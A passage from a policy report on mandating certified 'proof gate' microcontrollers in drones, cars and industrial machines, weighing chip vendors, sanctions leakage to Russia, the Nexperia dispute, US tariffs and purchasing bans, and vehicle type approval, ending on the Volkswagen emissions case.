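4. The vendor ships the gate inactive, so existing customers notice no change. Its free design software activates the gate in new projects unless the developer declines.
5. The builder of a covered machine sets the gate permanently to "on" before sale, and an inspector can read that setting.
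6. Once customers have qualified the new version, the vendor stops selling the old one.

The first chips with the check built in could probably be on sale within two or three years, allowing for redesign and requalification. Withdrawing the old chips would take much longer, because vendors often promise to supply a microcontroller for ten years or more, and industrial customers choose chips partly for that promise.

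The main difficulty is that a vendor doesn't know what its customers will build, since the same chip can run an electric toothbrush or a drone. If the gate is optional, a builder who wants an uncertified controller can buy a certified chip and leave the gate off. A mandatory gate would require toothbrush makers to get signed permissions for a harmless product. A vendor could make the gate permanently active only in its automotive and safety-certified families, but a builder avoiding certification would then buy from the general-purpose range. So the vendor can make the gate cheap and available, but someone further along the supply chain has to check that it is on.

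Using one vendor for several parts would make it easier to pair a certified controller with a certified gate driver, because the vendor could match the two without waiting for a competitor. Infineon sells microcontrollers, gate drivers and power transistors, and some of its motor chips combine the microcontroller and the driver. Infineon's *Analyst Call Q3 FY26 Intro Statement* (2026) reports that a car-software firm chose the company's microcontrollers, power-management chips and power switches for one design.

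### Are customers really tied to one vendor?

Changing microcontrollers means rewriting the parts of a program that deal with timers and pins, and in a car it also means requalifying the whole unit. This work keeps customers from switching for years. But it ties them to a chip family more than to the company that designed it, and other companies can make chips that imitate the family.

The early microcontrollers from GigaDevice, a Beijing company, use the same Arm core and pin layout as popular ST parts and run much the same programs. Several other Chinese vendors sell similar chips. GigaDevice's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 700 microcontrollers, made at nodes from 110 to 22 nm, including parts for industrial robots and motor control. Its microcontroller revenue grew 13 percent in 2025, on record shipments, while the world market shrank slightly. The company is still small. Its total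 revenue, including memory chips, was about $1.3 billion, equal to 6 percent of the world's microcontroller sales.

The car market is harder to enter. GigaDevice has shipped just over 8 million automotive microcontrollers in total. At Boulay's figure of 90 per car, that would supply fewer than 90,000 cars, or about a thousandth of one year's production. Infineon told investors in August that supply constraints in China's automotive chip market were creating opportunities for it, and that Xiaomi would use three of its microcontroller families in a unit that combines dashboard and driver-assistance functions. Infineon has an interest in sounding confident, but a Chinese company's choice of a German chip is fairly good evidence that substitutes are not yet good enough for cars.

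Vendors also have a lot to lose in China. Mainland China and Hong Kong provided 29 percent of Infineon's revenue in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Chinese customers might reject a gate whose keys a foreign body holds, and their government might ban it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in an AI chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Vendors would probably respond by making a separate version for China. ST could do this without much trouble because the Chinese foundry Hua Hong already makes microcontrollers for it to sell there.

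### Cheap chips and old stock

The two to four cents of extra silicon for a gate would add 40 to 80 percent to the price of a five-cent chip. Vendors of the cheapest chips would therefore resist a rule most, and they are mostly small firms with many distributors. Padauk, a Taiwanese company, has sold microcontrollers for about three cents. Its smallest chips have enough memory to open a valve, though not to fly a drone.

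The vendors outside the top five sell more than $4 billion worth of microcontrollers a year. Four million small drones would need 20 million microcontrollers, which at a dollar each would cost $20 million, less than half a percent of those vendors' sales.

Chips already in stock add to the supply. If half of the 20 billion microcontrollers sold each year go through distributors, and distributors hold ten weeks' worth, about 2 billion are in their warehouses at any time. Infineon's own inventory, including unfinished chips, equals more than five months of its production costs. Chips keep for years in dry storage, and customers who expect a change will order extra. Vendors know their largest customers well, but a distributor may sell ten chips to a buyer the vendor never hears of.

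### Western chips in Russian weapons

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence of what happens when governments try to keep ordinary chips from a determined buyer. The United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia in February 2022, and the main Western vendors stopped selling there. That August, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian military systems, most of them from American companies. A Ukrainian assessment of one Iranian-designed Shahed drone found 52 foreign components, 40 of them from 13 American companies.

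Later counts are larger. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and their international colleagues analysed about 2,800 foreign components in January 2024 and attributed 72 percent to companies with American headquarters. They calculated that Russia's imports of goods the allies had listed as critical on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had launched in one night contained 102,785 foreign-made components, or about 187 each.

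These figures are limited because investigators count only what they recover, "components" includes connectors and other parts as well as chips, and Ukraine has a reason to press for tighter sanctions. Some parts could have come from stock bought before 2022, though investigators have found others with later production dates. Sanctions have also raised Russia's costs. But the allies had laws, customs services and the vendors' cooperation, and Russia still obtained enough chips to make thousands of drones a month. A smaller group seeking a few hundred controllers would have an easier task.

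### The Nexperia dispute

Cutting off chips can hurt ordinary industry much more than it hurts a determined buyer. The Dutch company Nexperia, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents, but not microcontrollers. The Dutch government intervened at the end of September 2025 to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China, and a Dutch court then removed Wingtech from control. In early October, Beijing banned exports of Nexperia's chips from its plant in Dongguan, which packages chips made in its European fabs. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from that plant, according to the head of its Chinese business in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

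Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and cut it elsewhere in North America. Other companies make equivalent parts, but carmakers had to qualify them first and held little stock. Nexperia's Dutch management applied its own pressure in late October by stopping wafer shipments to Dongguan. Beijing then began to allow exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The shortages then eased, but the company remains split along national lines, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

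The split has deepened in 2026. The Chinese business started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and has since resumed work at Dongguan. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the allegations. In May it had already sued Nexperia's companies and managers in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and a Chinese court froze assets in August (ABC Color, 2026, *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones*). The managers appointed by the Dutch court have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest, which Wingtech calls expropriation.

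Chinese and Dutch courts have issued conflicting orders. A Dongguan court has barred six parties from selling shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain patents and other assets, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech will appeal and argues that the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. The dispute has hurt Wingtech, whose shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

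The dispute shows the risk of a rule on proof gates that relies on where a vendor has its headquarters. The Dutch authorities gained control of the company but not of the plant that finished most of its chips, and within a year that plant was using other wafers. Infineon packages chips in Wuxi, and Beijing could put similar pressure on it. The dispute also shows that carmakers would quickly ask for relief if a rule interrupted supply, even of parts that cost a few cents.

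### Conditional supply and denial

| | Conditional supply | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers? | Yes: five vendors earn about 80 percent of revenue, all outside China | No: the others sell enough for any determined builder |
| Poor substitutes? | In cars, yes, for some years; much less so in general-purpose chips | No: compatible parts run much the same programs |
| Visible holders? | Partly: vendors know large customers, but not distributors' small ones | No: billions of chips are in stock or in use |
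| Lasting hold? | Probably for several product generations in cars | No: each refusal gives buyers a reason to switch |

Conditional supply through the vendors looks better than any control on tools or design software. A few companies could put a gate into most new cars and much industrial equipment at a modest cost per chip, and the governments that would have to require it already regulate the security of these products. It would work best if all five vendors moved together, because customers who dislike the gate could otherwise switch to a rival. Governments should start with automotive and safety-certified families, where customers find it hardest to switch and already expect to pay for testing.

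Having vendors deny chips to buyers would not work as a way to enforce a proof-gate rule. It would cost Infineon more than a quarter of its revenue if it applied to China, invite retaliation of the kind that stopped car plants in 2025, and still leave a determined builder with plenty of other chips.

### What failure would look like

The body that signs permissions would have the best evidence, because it could compare the number of gates builders activate with the number of covered machines they sell. If drone makers buy millions of gated chips but activate the gate on only a fraction of them, they are treating it as optional.

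Vendors' reports would show whether customers are avoiding the new chips. Sales of older families should fall once gated versions arrive, apart from a burst of final orders. If sales stay level for several years, or if distributors' stocks keep rising, builders are putting off the change. A steady fall in the top five's 80 percent share would be a worse sign, especially outside China. A jump in GigaDevice's automotive shipments, from 8 million in total to tens of millions a year, would also be a worse sign, because the vendors' hold is strongest in cars.

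Investigators who take apart seized drones and other machines could check when the controllers were made. Some uncertified chips would turn up for many years because of old stock. But if most of the uncertified chips are new, vendors outside the rule are supplying the builders.

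## Using tariffs, purchasing bans and supplier declarations

Vendors can build a gate into their chips, but a machine builder can still buy a chip without one elsewhere, so someone has to check what goes into each machine. Since 2018 the United States has been trying to discourage the use of chips made in China. It puts tariffs on these chips, will soon stop federal agencies from buying products that contain some of them, and makes carmakers declare that certain parts have no Chinese supplier. These rules pick out chips by maker or country, whereas a certified-chip mandate (a law allowing a covered machine on the market only if its controller contains an approved gate) would do so by what the chips can do. Officials enforcing it would still face many of the same problems, such as finding a small part inside a large product and holding a company responsible for it.

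### What a chip duty adds to the price of a machine

The United States put a 25 percent duty on Chinese semiconductors in August 2018 and raised it to 50 percent on 1 January 2025. Mondaq lists the 18 tariff codes it covers, which range from purified silicon and blank wafers to diodes, transistors and "processors and controllers". The codes apply regardless of process node, so they cover nearly every chip a machine uses to turn a command into motor movement.

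If a $0.50 microcontroller controls a $2,000 machine, a 50 percent duty on the chip adds $0.25, or 0.0125 percent of the machine's price. With 20 such chips in the machine, the duty adds $5, or 0.25 percent. The duty on a single chip would have to be 4,000 percent to raise the machine's price by 1 percent. If the chip arrives already soldered into the machine, the importer pays the rate for the machine and nothing extra for the chip.

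The duty matters more to companies that import chips by the million. In BIS's survey of mature chips, suppliers that could compare prices found 72 percent of their wafers cheaper at a Chinese foundry, with a median saving of 10 percent. A 50 percent duty more than cancels that saving. But it also gives a slight advantage to companies that assemble their machines abroad, since the Chinese chips inside those machines enter the United States untaxed. American customs officials have also generally treated a chip as a product of the country where it is packaged, which may not be the country where it was fabricated.

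A tax on uncertified chips would also have uneven effects. It might lead an appliance maker to switch to certified chips, but a 50 percent tax would add only $1.25 to the cost of a small drone with five controllers.

### The extra duty at 0 percent, and the changes of autumn 2026

On 23 December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) decided that China's chip policies justified another duty on top of the existing 50 percent. It set the rate at 0 percent until 23 June 2027 and committed to announcing the next rate by 24 May 2027. The extra duty covers the same 18 tariff codes and, like the existing one, excludes goods that contain chips. Mondaq describes the unannounced rate as leverage, because the president can set it according to how trade talks with China go.

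Those talks have changed little. By early October 2026, USTR had agreed to keep first-term tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods, as domestic companies had asked, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. That sum matches the first two tariff lists of 2018, the second of which included chips, so the 50 percent duty presumably continues. On 9 November China extended its suspension of a 24 percent duty on American goods by two months but kept a separate 10 percent duty, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). The same day, USTR extended some exemptions from its own tariffs and postponed port fees for another two months, according to *USTR Keeps China Import Relief As Trade Talks Continue* (Moroses, 2026).

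On 25 November USTR proposed tariffs on nearly all goods from 14 economies that it accuses of building too many factories. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations* (2026) puts the rate for most Chinese goods at up to 20 percent, including a 12.5 percent duty over forced labour that already applies to many of them. If talks fail, USTR may raise the rate to 40 percent. The older duties would still apply, so a Chinese chip could face a total duty of 70 percent, or 90 percent with the higher rate. Even at 90 percent, the duty on the $0.50 controller would be $0.45, or 0.0225 percent of the machine's price. None of these announcements, as trade lawyers describe them, changes the 0 percent rate or the June 2027 date.

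The proposal would affect machines far more than chips. The duty on a $2,000 machine from China would be up to $400 under the combined 20 percent rate, 1,600 times the present duty on its controller. The duty would be the same whether or not the controller came from a Chinese fab. Household appliances and toys are on the list of exempt Chinese goods, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), so the proposal would not affect some machines at all. Comments are due by 5 January 2027 and hearings start on 25 January.

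The US government has also considered taxing the chips inside imported goods. In January 2026 it put a separate 25 percent duty on some advanced computing chips, and in August officials were discussing whether to extend later duties to products such as laptops and servers, according to *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026). Mondaq suggests that importers might then owe duty on the value of the chips in a finished product, as they already do for some steel and aluminium goods. Duties would then reach chips inside machines, but only if importers knew which chips their machines contained.

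The legal basis of a tariff also affects how long it lasts. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers, and the new proposals largely recreate them. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) describes the replacements as more durable because the law behind them requires an investigation, findings and public comment. A certified-chip mandate has to last as long as the machines it covers, so it would need at least as thorough a process.

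### A purchasing ban that starts in December 2027

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronic products that include chips from SMIC or from the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The act does not name Hua Hong, but the Commerce and Defense secretaries can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government. The ban applies to these companies' chips at any node, so it covers a 180 nm gate driver from SMIC as well as a phone processor.

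For critical systems, such as those that command military forces, the ban also stops agencies from buying a product that uses another product containing a banned chip. FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), the draft rule from the agencies that write federal purchasing regulations, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains a banned chip, an agency cannot buy the station. A certified-chip mandate could treat a plant computer the same way if it commands motor drives that have no gate.

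Under the draft, a company that bids for a federal contract certifies that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products. If it does not know where the chips came from, it must ask its suppliers to inquire and certify, and they may have to ask theirs. Each company may rely on its supplier's certificate unless it has reason to doubt it, and no company has to commission an audit. If a bidder finds a banned chip, it reports it, and the agency looks for an exception, seeks a waiver or picks another bidder. After winning the contract, a company has 72 hours to report a banned chip, although the act would have allowed up to 60 days.

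The exceptions are wide:

- Agencies can keep equipment they bought before the deadline, and can go on buying spare parts with banned chips for as long as it stays in service.
- Commercial products with no alternative source have an extra year, until 23 December 2028.
- Most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, fall outside the ban, though computing and telecommunications services do not.
- If officials add a chipmaker to the list after an agency has signed a contract, that contract can usually run on.

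The head of an agency can also waive the ban for two years at a time, with no limit on renewals. The agency head must first find that no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and that the waiver would not harm critical national security interests. The FAR Council presents waivers as a temporary step toward compliance, but the spare-parts exception has no end date. A waterworks controller that lasts 20 years could legally receive banned replacement chips into the late 2040s.

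### What industry asked for, and what the drafters gave up

Eighteen organisations commented when the FAR Council first asked for views in 2024. Some opposed the whole approach because banned parts can enter a product at almost every stage of manufacture. Others wanted the council to go no further than Congress required, limit the cost of compliance, protect trade secrets, or let purchasing officers decide when the ban should apply.

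The council refused to exempt commercial products or small purchases, since many devices that agencies depend on cost little, but it allowed the extra year for products without an alternative. It also considered making contractors submit evidence, such as a hardware bill of materials (a list of every part in a product), but dropped the idea because of the cost and because few electronics companies use such lists. That leaves the government relying on signed statements it has no routine way to check, though the council thinks the penalties for false statements will deter cheating.

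The council estimates the total cost at $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Most of the total is for paperwork. An inquiry costs a main contractor about $1,100 in the first year and a supplier $380, but redesigning a product to remove a banned chip costs between $150,000 and $500,000. The total stays modest because the council expects only 115 companies to need a redesign. A certified-chip mandate would require a redesign of nearly every covered machine. At the council's average of $325,000, redesigning 10,000 models would cost $3.25 billion.

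### How many companies know where their chips come from

The BIS survey casts doubt on both the certificates and the estimate of 115. The agency, which released the results in December 2024, questioned companies with nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue, in industries from aerospace to medical devices. Their products contained about $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales in 2023. Of these companies, 44 percent could not tell whether they used chips from Chinese-owned foundries, 38 percent knew that they did, and only 17 percent could confirm that they did not.

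Products accounting for 66 percent of revenue contained or probably contained at least one chip from a Chinese foundry. The share rises to 84 percent when chips from foreign-owned fabs in China are included. Yet Chinese foundries made only about 2.8 percent of all the chips in these products, and 1.3 percent by value. A small share of chips can reach most products because each product contains so many. If each chip independently had a 2.8 percent chance of coming from a Chinese foundry, a product with 38 chips would have a 66 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.972<sup>38</sup>), and a car with 1,700 chips would contain about 48 on average. The real distribution is less even, since three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the Chinese chips in BIS's estimate.

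Brand names do not help a buyer trace these chips, because American and European companies designed virtually all of them. Companies that supplied the defence industry could name the foundry for 23 percent of the defence products they knew or expected to contain Chinese chips, which was little better than other companies did.

The FAR Council nevertheless assumes that 5 percent of the main contractors that must inquire will have a banned chip to disclose. Part of the difference arises because the BIS survey counted every Chinese-owned foundry, and because many contractors sell simpler goods than the large companies it covered. But SMIC and Hua Hong made 78 percent of the chips that American suppliers ordered from Chinese foundries. The 5 percent is more believable as an estimate of how many contractors will find a banned chip than of how many have one.

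In the survey, about 72 percent of the products had at least some sales into government supply chains, so a manufacturer that did not want to make two versions might change the whole line to keep government business. But those sales made up only 10 percent of total sales and 2.3 percent of the chips. A company could reasonably give up the government's business instead, especially if it sells cheap machines.

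### The connected-vehicle rule

The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, published in January 2025, makes the seller of the finished product responsible. It covers two systems in passenger vehicles, the one that connects a car to outside networks and the one that drives it without a human. Carmakers may not sell a car in the United States if the software for either system comes from a company under Chinese or Russian control. The rule also bars imports of connection hardware from such companies.

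The software ban starts with cars of model year 2027, which are now on sale. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. This gave suppliers about four years to replace chips and modules. The schedule is more realistic than a single date for all products, because carmakers already redesign and test by model year.

A carmaker or hardware importer has to file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year, certifying that it has not broken the rule, and keep the supporting records for ten years. The department had proposed requiring bills of materials for hardware and software with each filing, but dropped this after carmakers objected. Both rules therefore require a signed certification instead of the parts list their drafters had considered.

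The rule covers microcontrollers only if they serve the connection system, and it leaves out simple parts such as diodes and transistors. It therefore does not cover a steering microcontroller from a Chinese fab, even though that chip helps control the car's movement. The department's draft would also have given a general permission to makers of fewer than 1,000 covered vehicles a year. That makes sense for a specialist sports-car company, but an equivalent exemption for drones or robots would excuse the small builders that are most important for a rule on proof gates to cover.

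### What a certified-chip mandate could copy

| Rule | Worth copying | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent duty on Chinese chips | A customs declaration for every shipment | Chips inside machines; too small to change a machine's price |
| Section 5949 | Certificates at each level of supply; protection for companies that report a problem | Unknown origins; spare parts; private buyers |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Phase-in by model year; a yearly declaration by the seller | Chips outside the two named systems; evidence stays with the company |

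Certified chips should be easier to trace than Chinese ones. A contractor under Section 5949 has to show that none of several hundred chips came from a banned company, and nothing on the chips records who made them. Under a certified-chip mandate, the seller would have to show that particular chips contain a working gate. An inspector could send such a chip a random number and have it sign the number with a key that the vendor stored in it at the factory. The test would take about a second and would not rely on a supplier's declaration.

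However, the test would not reveal a second controller that can drive the same motor, so the seller would have to declare every chip on the path from command to actuator. A small drone might have a dozen such chips, far fewer than the 1,700 chips in a car, and the manufacturer chose them itself. Occasional teardowns could then check the declarations, though neither American rule provides for routine teardowns.

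A tariff could support the mandate if it applied to whole machines and was lower for those with the gate. Spreading a $325,000 redesign over 10,000 machines adds $32.50 to each, or 1.6 percent of a $2,000 price, so any larger difference in duty would make the certified version cheaper to import. The 20 percent duty that USTR has proposed for Chinese goods is more than ten times as large. A pump importer would respond to such a difference, but someone who builds a machine from loose parts would not pay the duty on finished machines.

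Section 5949 also shields a contractor from civil liability for reporting a banned chip in another company's product. A contractor that assembled the product itself is protected only if it documents a thorough effort to find and remove such chips. Under a rule without similar protection, a machine builder that discovered an ungated controller in its own stock would have good reason not to report it.

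### Objections from industry and from China

American chip companies want action against Chinese subsidies, but their association, the SIA, urged USTR to take each step of its investigation carefully, partly because Chinese foundries also make chips for its members. American suppliers told BIS that no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips they had made at Chinese foundries. A mandate would face the same problem if it shut out those foundries, but not if it let them make certified chips.

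Carmakers objected mainly to the timetable. John Bozzella, who heads their main American association, said the lead time in the draft vehicle rule would be enough for some manufacturers but too short for others. Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by China's Geely, warned that the draft would in effect bar it from selling cars in America, including those it builds in South Carolina. Under a proof gate, the owner's nationality would not matter.

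Chinese critics see the American measures as protectionism. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology industry alliance, told Ma that tariffs cannot move chip production, because companies choose where to build based on cost, talent and nearby suppliers. He expects the tariffs to do little direct harm to Chinese chipmakers, but more to exporters of laptops and other electronics if the duties widen. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security when the vehicle rule appeared.

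A certified-chip mandate could avoid some of this if it applied equally to all countries. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers lets governments set safety requirements for products, provided that they treat foreign and domestic goods alike and restrict trade no more than necessary. Chinese vendors would therefore need to be able to get a gate approved on the same terms as Infineon. Governments would still have to decide who signs the permissions, since Chinese customers may not accept a foreign signer. Each country could appoint its own certifier, but other governments would then have to trust a Chinese certifier for every machine they import from China.

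## Approving finished machines instead of chips

Companies that sign declarations about the chips in their products often cannot trace those chips. A government can avoid that problem by testing the machine. Type approval is official permission to sell a model of machine after a sample has passed tests, and Europe, China, Japan and many other places already use it for cars. If approval required a working proof gate, the builder would have to install one regardless of where its chips came from.

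### How a car gets its approval

The best existing model for a gate rule is the United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, because it deals with electronics. *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) applies to any road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit (a computer that runs some function of the vehicle), regardless of the unit's computing power.

The approval authority first assesses the manufacturer, which must show that it can find and manage cyber risks while it designs and builds a vehicle model, and for as long as any vehicle of that model is still running. If the authority is satisfied, it certifies the company's management system for up to three years.

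The manufacturer then applies for approval of one model. It submits a description of the electronics, a risk assessment, its protective measures, its test results and an explanation of how it manages risks from suppliers. If a supplier's design is secret, the authority must still receive enough of it, in confidence, to do its checks. The authority or a testing organisation it appoints reads the documents and then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete or the information is insufficient. Within 14 days of granting an approval, it uploads the documents to a database where other authorities can study and dispute them. Under a UN agreement of 1958, countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer needs only one for each model.

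Checks continue after sales begin. The authority normally inspects the production controls at each factory every three years. The manufacturer reports at least once a year on attacks and on whether its protections still work, and it must notify the authority of any change that affects security. A separate EU law requires national authorities to test vehicles already on sale, with at least one check for every 40,000 new registrations. If samples fail, the approval authority can withdraw the approval and must tell the other countries.

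UN Regulation No. 156 applies the same method to software updates. A carmaker must have a certified process for updates, protect them from tampering, and consult the authority about any update that affects an approved feature. A gate rule would need something similar, because otherwise an update could switch off the gate after the test.

These rules have changed what companies sell. Regulation 155 has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new models in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not comply.

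### Similar rules in Europe and China

China does not belong to the 1958 agreement and does not accept UN approvals, but it has written similar rules. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving*, from Europe's standards office in Beijing, describes mandatory standards on vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) that took effect on 1 January 2026. GII Research, which sells market reports, finds that carmakers now need certified management systems for both to sell cars in the EU and in China.

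A carmaker that sells in both markets therefore answers much the same questions from both governments, even though they disagree about chips and tariffs. The governments did not need a treaty for this, because each was trying to keep its own roads safe. Rules on proof gates could spread in the same way.

Car cybersecurity rules are only a partial parallel, because they leave manufacturers some choice of protections, whereas a gate rule would prescribe a particular part and need an authority to sign permissions. GII Research notes that the Chinese standard also requires companies to store data inside China, so similar rules can still produce separate versions of a car.

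China is also moving towards something closer to a proof. From 1 January 2027 it will enforce a mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). TechNode gives 1 July 2027 as the date for another standard, on cars that can drive themselves under limited conditions. Under the later standard, assessors will run tests and examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). That evidence could include a formal proof that the car cannot exceed a set speed. But the assessor would read the proof once for each model, while a gate checks permission whenever the machine acts.

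### Adding a gate to the test

An approval test for a gate could be fairly short. The tester would send the machine commands with no permission, with an expired one and with one issued to a different machine. Each would be tried through every input, including the network connection, diagnostic port and front panel, and the motor should stay still each time. The tester would then check that a valid permission works within its limits and that the machine can always stop. Regulation 155 already requires carmakers to consider related attacks, such as replayed messages, stolen keys and falsified brake settings.

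The condition would reach chipmakers through purchase contracts. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and that they must pass security requirements down to their suppliers. A carmaker that needed a gate would order certified microcontrollers and matching gate drivers from Infineon or GigaDevice. Chips from Shanghai and Dresden would face the same test, so nobody would need to know which fab made them. The condition would not affect chips sold on their own or those that play no part in moving the machine.

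There are also far fewer approvals than chips. No public count covers every country, so this estimate of approvals is rough. If an average car model sells 50,000 a year, the 90 million vehicles built each year include about 1,800 models. If manufacturers replace each model every six years, authorities review about 300 new models a year. Variants, major updates and separate approvals in different markets might raise the total to 3,000 decisions. A year's vehicles contain at least 4 billion microcontrollers, so each decision would cover more than a million on average.

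Factory machines are harder, because a builder may sell only twenty of a model. Approving every model separately would cost far more per machine.

### Factory machines and functional safety

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. For most machines, however, the builder assesses its own product. The regulation requires an independent assessment only for a short list of products, including safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. Lawmakers who wanted industrial robots to be independently assessed before sale could add them to that list.

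The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products, including some chips, but exempts vehicles that need type approval. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The act puts microcontrollers with security functions in a stricter category and requires an outside assessment for tamper-resistant ones. A certified chip would probably fall into one of these groups, so Europe will already have assessors who could examine it.

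Functional-safety certification is one way to handle machines made in small numbers. The international standard IEC 61508 sets out how to design electronics whose failure could hurt someone, such as a circuit that stops a press when a guard opens. Private firms, including Germany's TÜV companies, certify products against it. Certification is mostly voluntary, but many industrial buyers insist on it. The certifier examines the whole safety function, from the sensor through the controller to the valve or motor, which is the path a gate has to control. A builder can put a certified motor drive into many different machines, so one approval of the drive would cover them all.

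The standard grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. At its third level, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously once in 10 million to 100 million hours, or about 1,100 to 11,000 years. Many drives have a safe torque off function certified to the second or third level. But these figures describe random faults. Even if a gate failed at random only once in a thousand years, an attacker who found a flaw in it could defeat it and then use the same flaw on every copy. A certifier would have to add attack testing by independent specialists.

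### American radio approval and foreign drones

The United States has no type approval for cars because it lets carmakers certify their own, but it does require approval for radio equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up this system to prevent interference. A radio transmitter needs laboratory tests and a certificate from an approved private body, while suppliers of many other digital devices can declare that their products comply.

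Since December 2025 the FCC has used the system against foreign drones. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) put all foreign-made drones and their critical components, including flight controllers, motors and batteries, on its Covered List of products judged a risk to national security. New models on the list cannot get an authorization, so nobody can lawfully import or sell them. The government cited surveillance, remote interference and attacks on crowded events, but it also wanted to build up an American drone industry. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) added inverters and mobile robots in July 2026. The law firm Pillsbury says the robot category leaves out vehicles and fixed industrial robots.

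The order in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) also denies approval to a device containing a "logic-bearing" part from a listed company, whoever assembled it, if that company could not have got the whole device approved. The rule took effect on 13 October, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026). The definition covers parts, including single chips, that use digital techniques and more than 9,000 timing pulses a second. The 16 MHz chip that runs Grbl operates at about 1,800 times that rate. The FCC expects a motor controller board to count as logic-bearing, but a bare motor would not. A certified-chip mandate could reuse this definition and replace the list of companies with a test for the gate.

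Trade associations objected that the definition was vague and that manufacturers could not trace their parts. The FCC replied that hardware bills of materials are common in supply-chain management. The FAR Council had concluded the opposite, and the BIS survey supports the council. The FCC rule also leaves out most of the chips that matter here. One commenter wanted it to cover SMIC and the other chipmakers named in Section 5949, but the FCC said it cannot add companies to the list on its own.

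Exceptions have multiplied. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* describes exemptions for toys under 150 grams, products on a Defense Department list, and American-made drones whose domestic parts account for more than 65 percent of the cost. Other manufacturers can seek a conditional approval by submitting a full list of parts and a plan to move production to the United States. The FCC had amended the drone entry four times by late July. In October the Department of War cleared a robotic floor cleaner, according to ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026), and *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reported more exemptions in November. The parts list would be worth copying in a gate rule, but the production requirement would not, because an American factory does not make an ungated drone safer.

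The FCC would also be an awkward agency to run a gate rule. Its authority comes from communications laws, and in 2024 a federal court found one of its Covered List definitions "unjustifiably broad". Its rules normally exempt digital electronics used only in vehicles, household appliances or the control systems of factories and utilities, although covered equipment loses the exemption. Congress would probably have to pass a separate law for steering units and pumping stations.

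### What the Volkswagen tests missed

The Volkswagen emissions case shows how a manufacturer can pass an approval test with a product that breaks the rule. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software detected this from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive, and then ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

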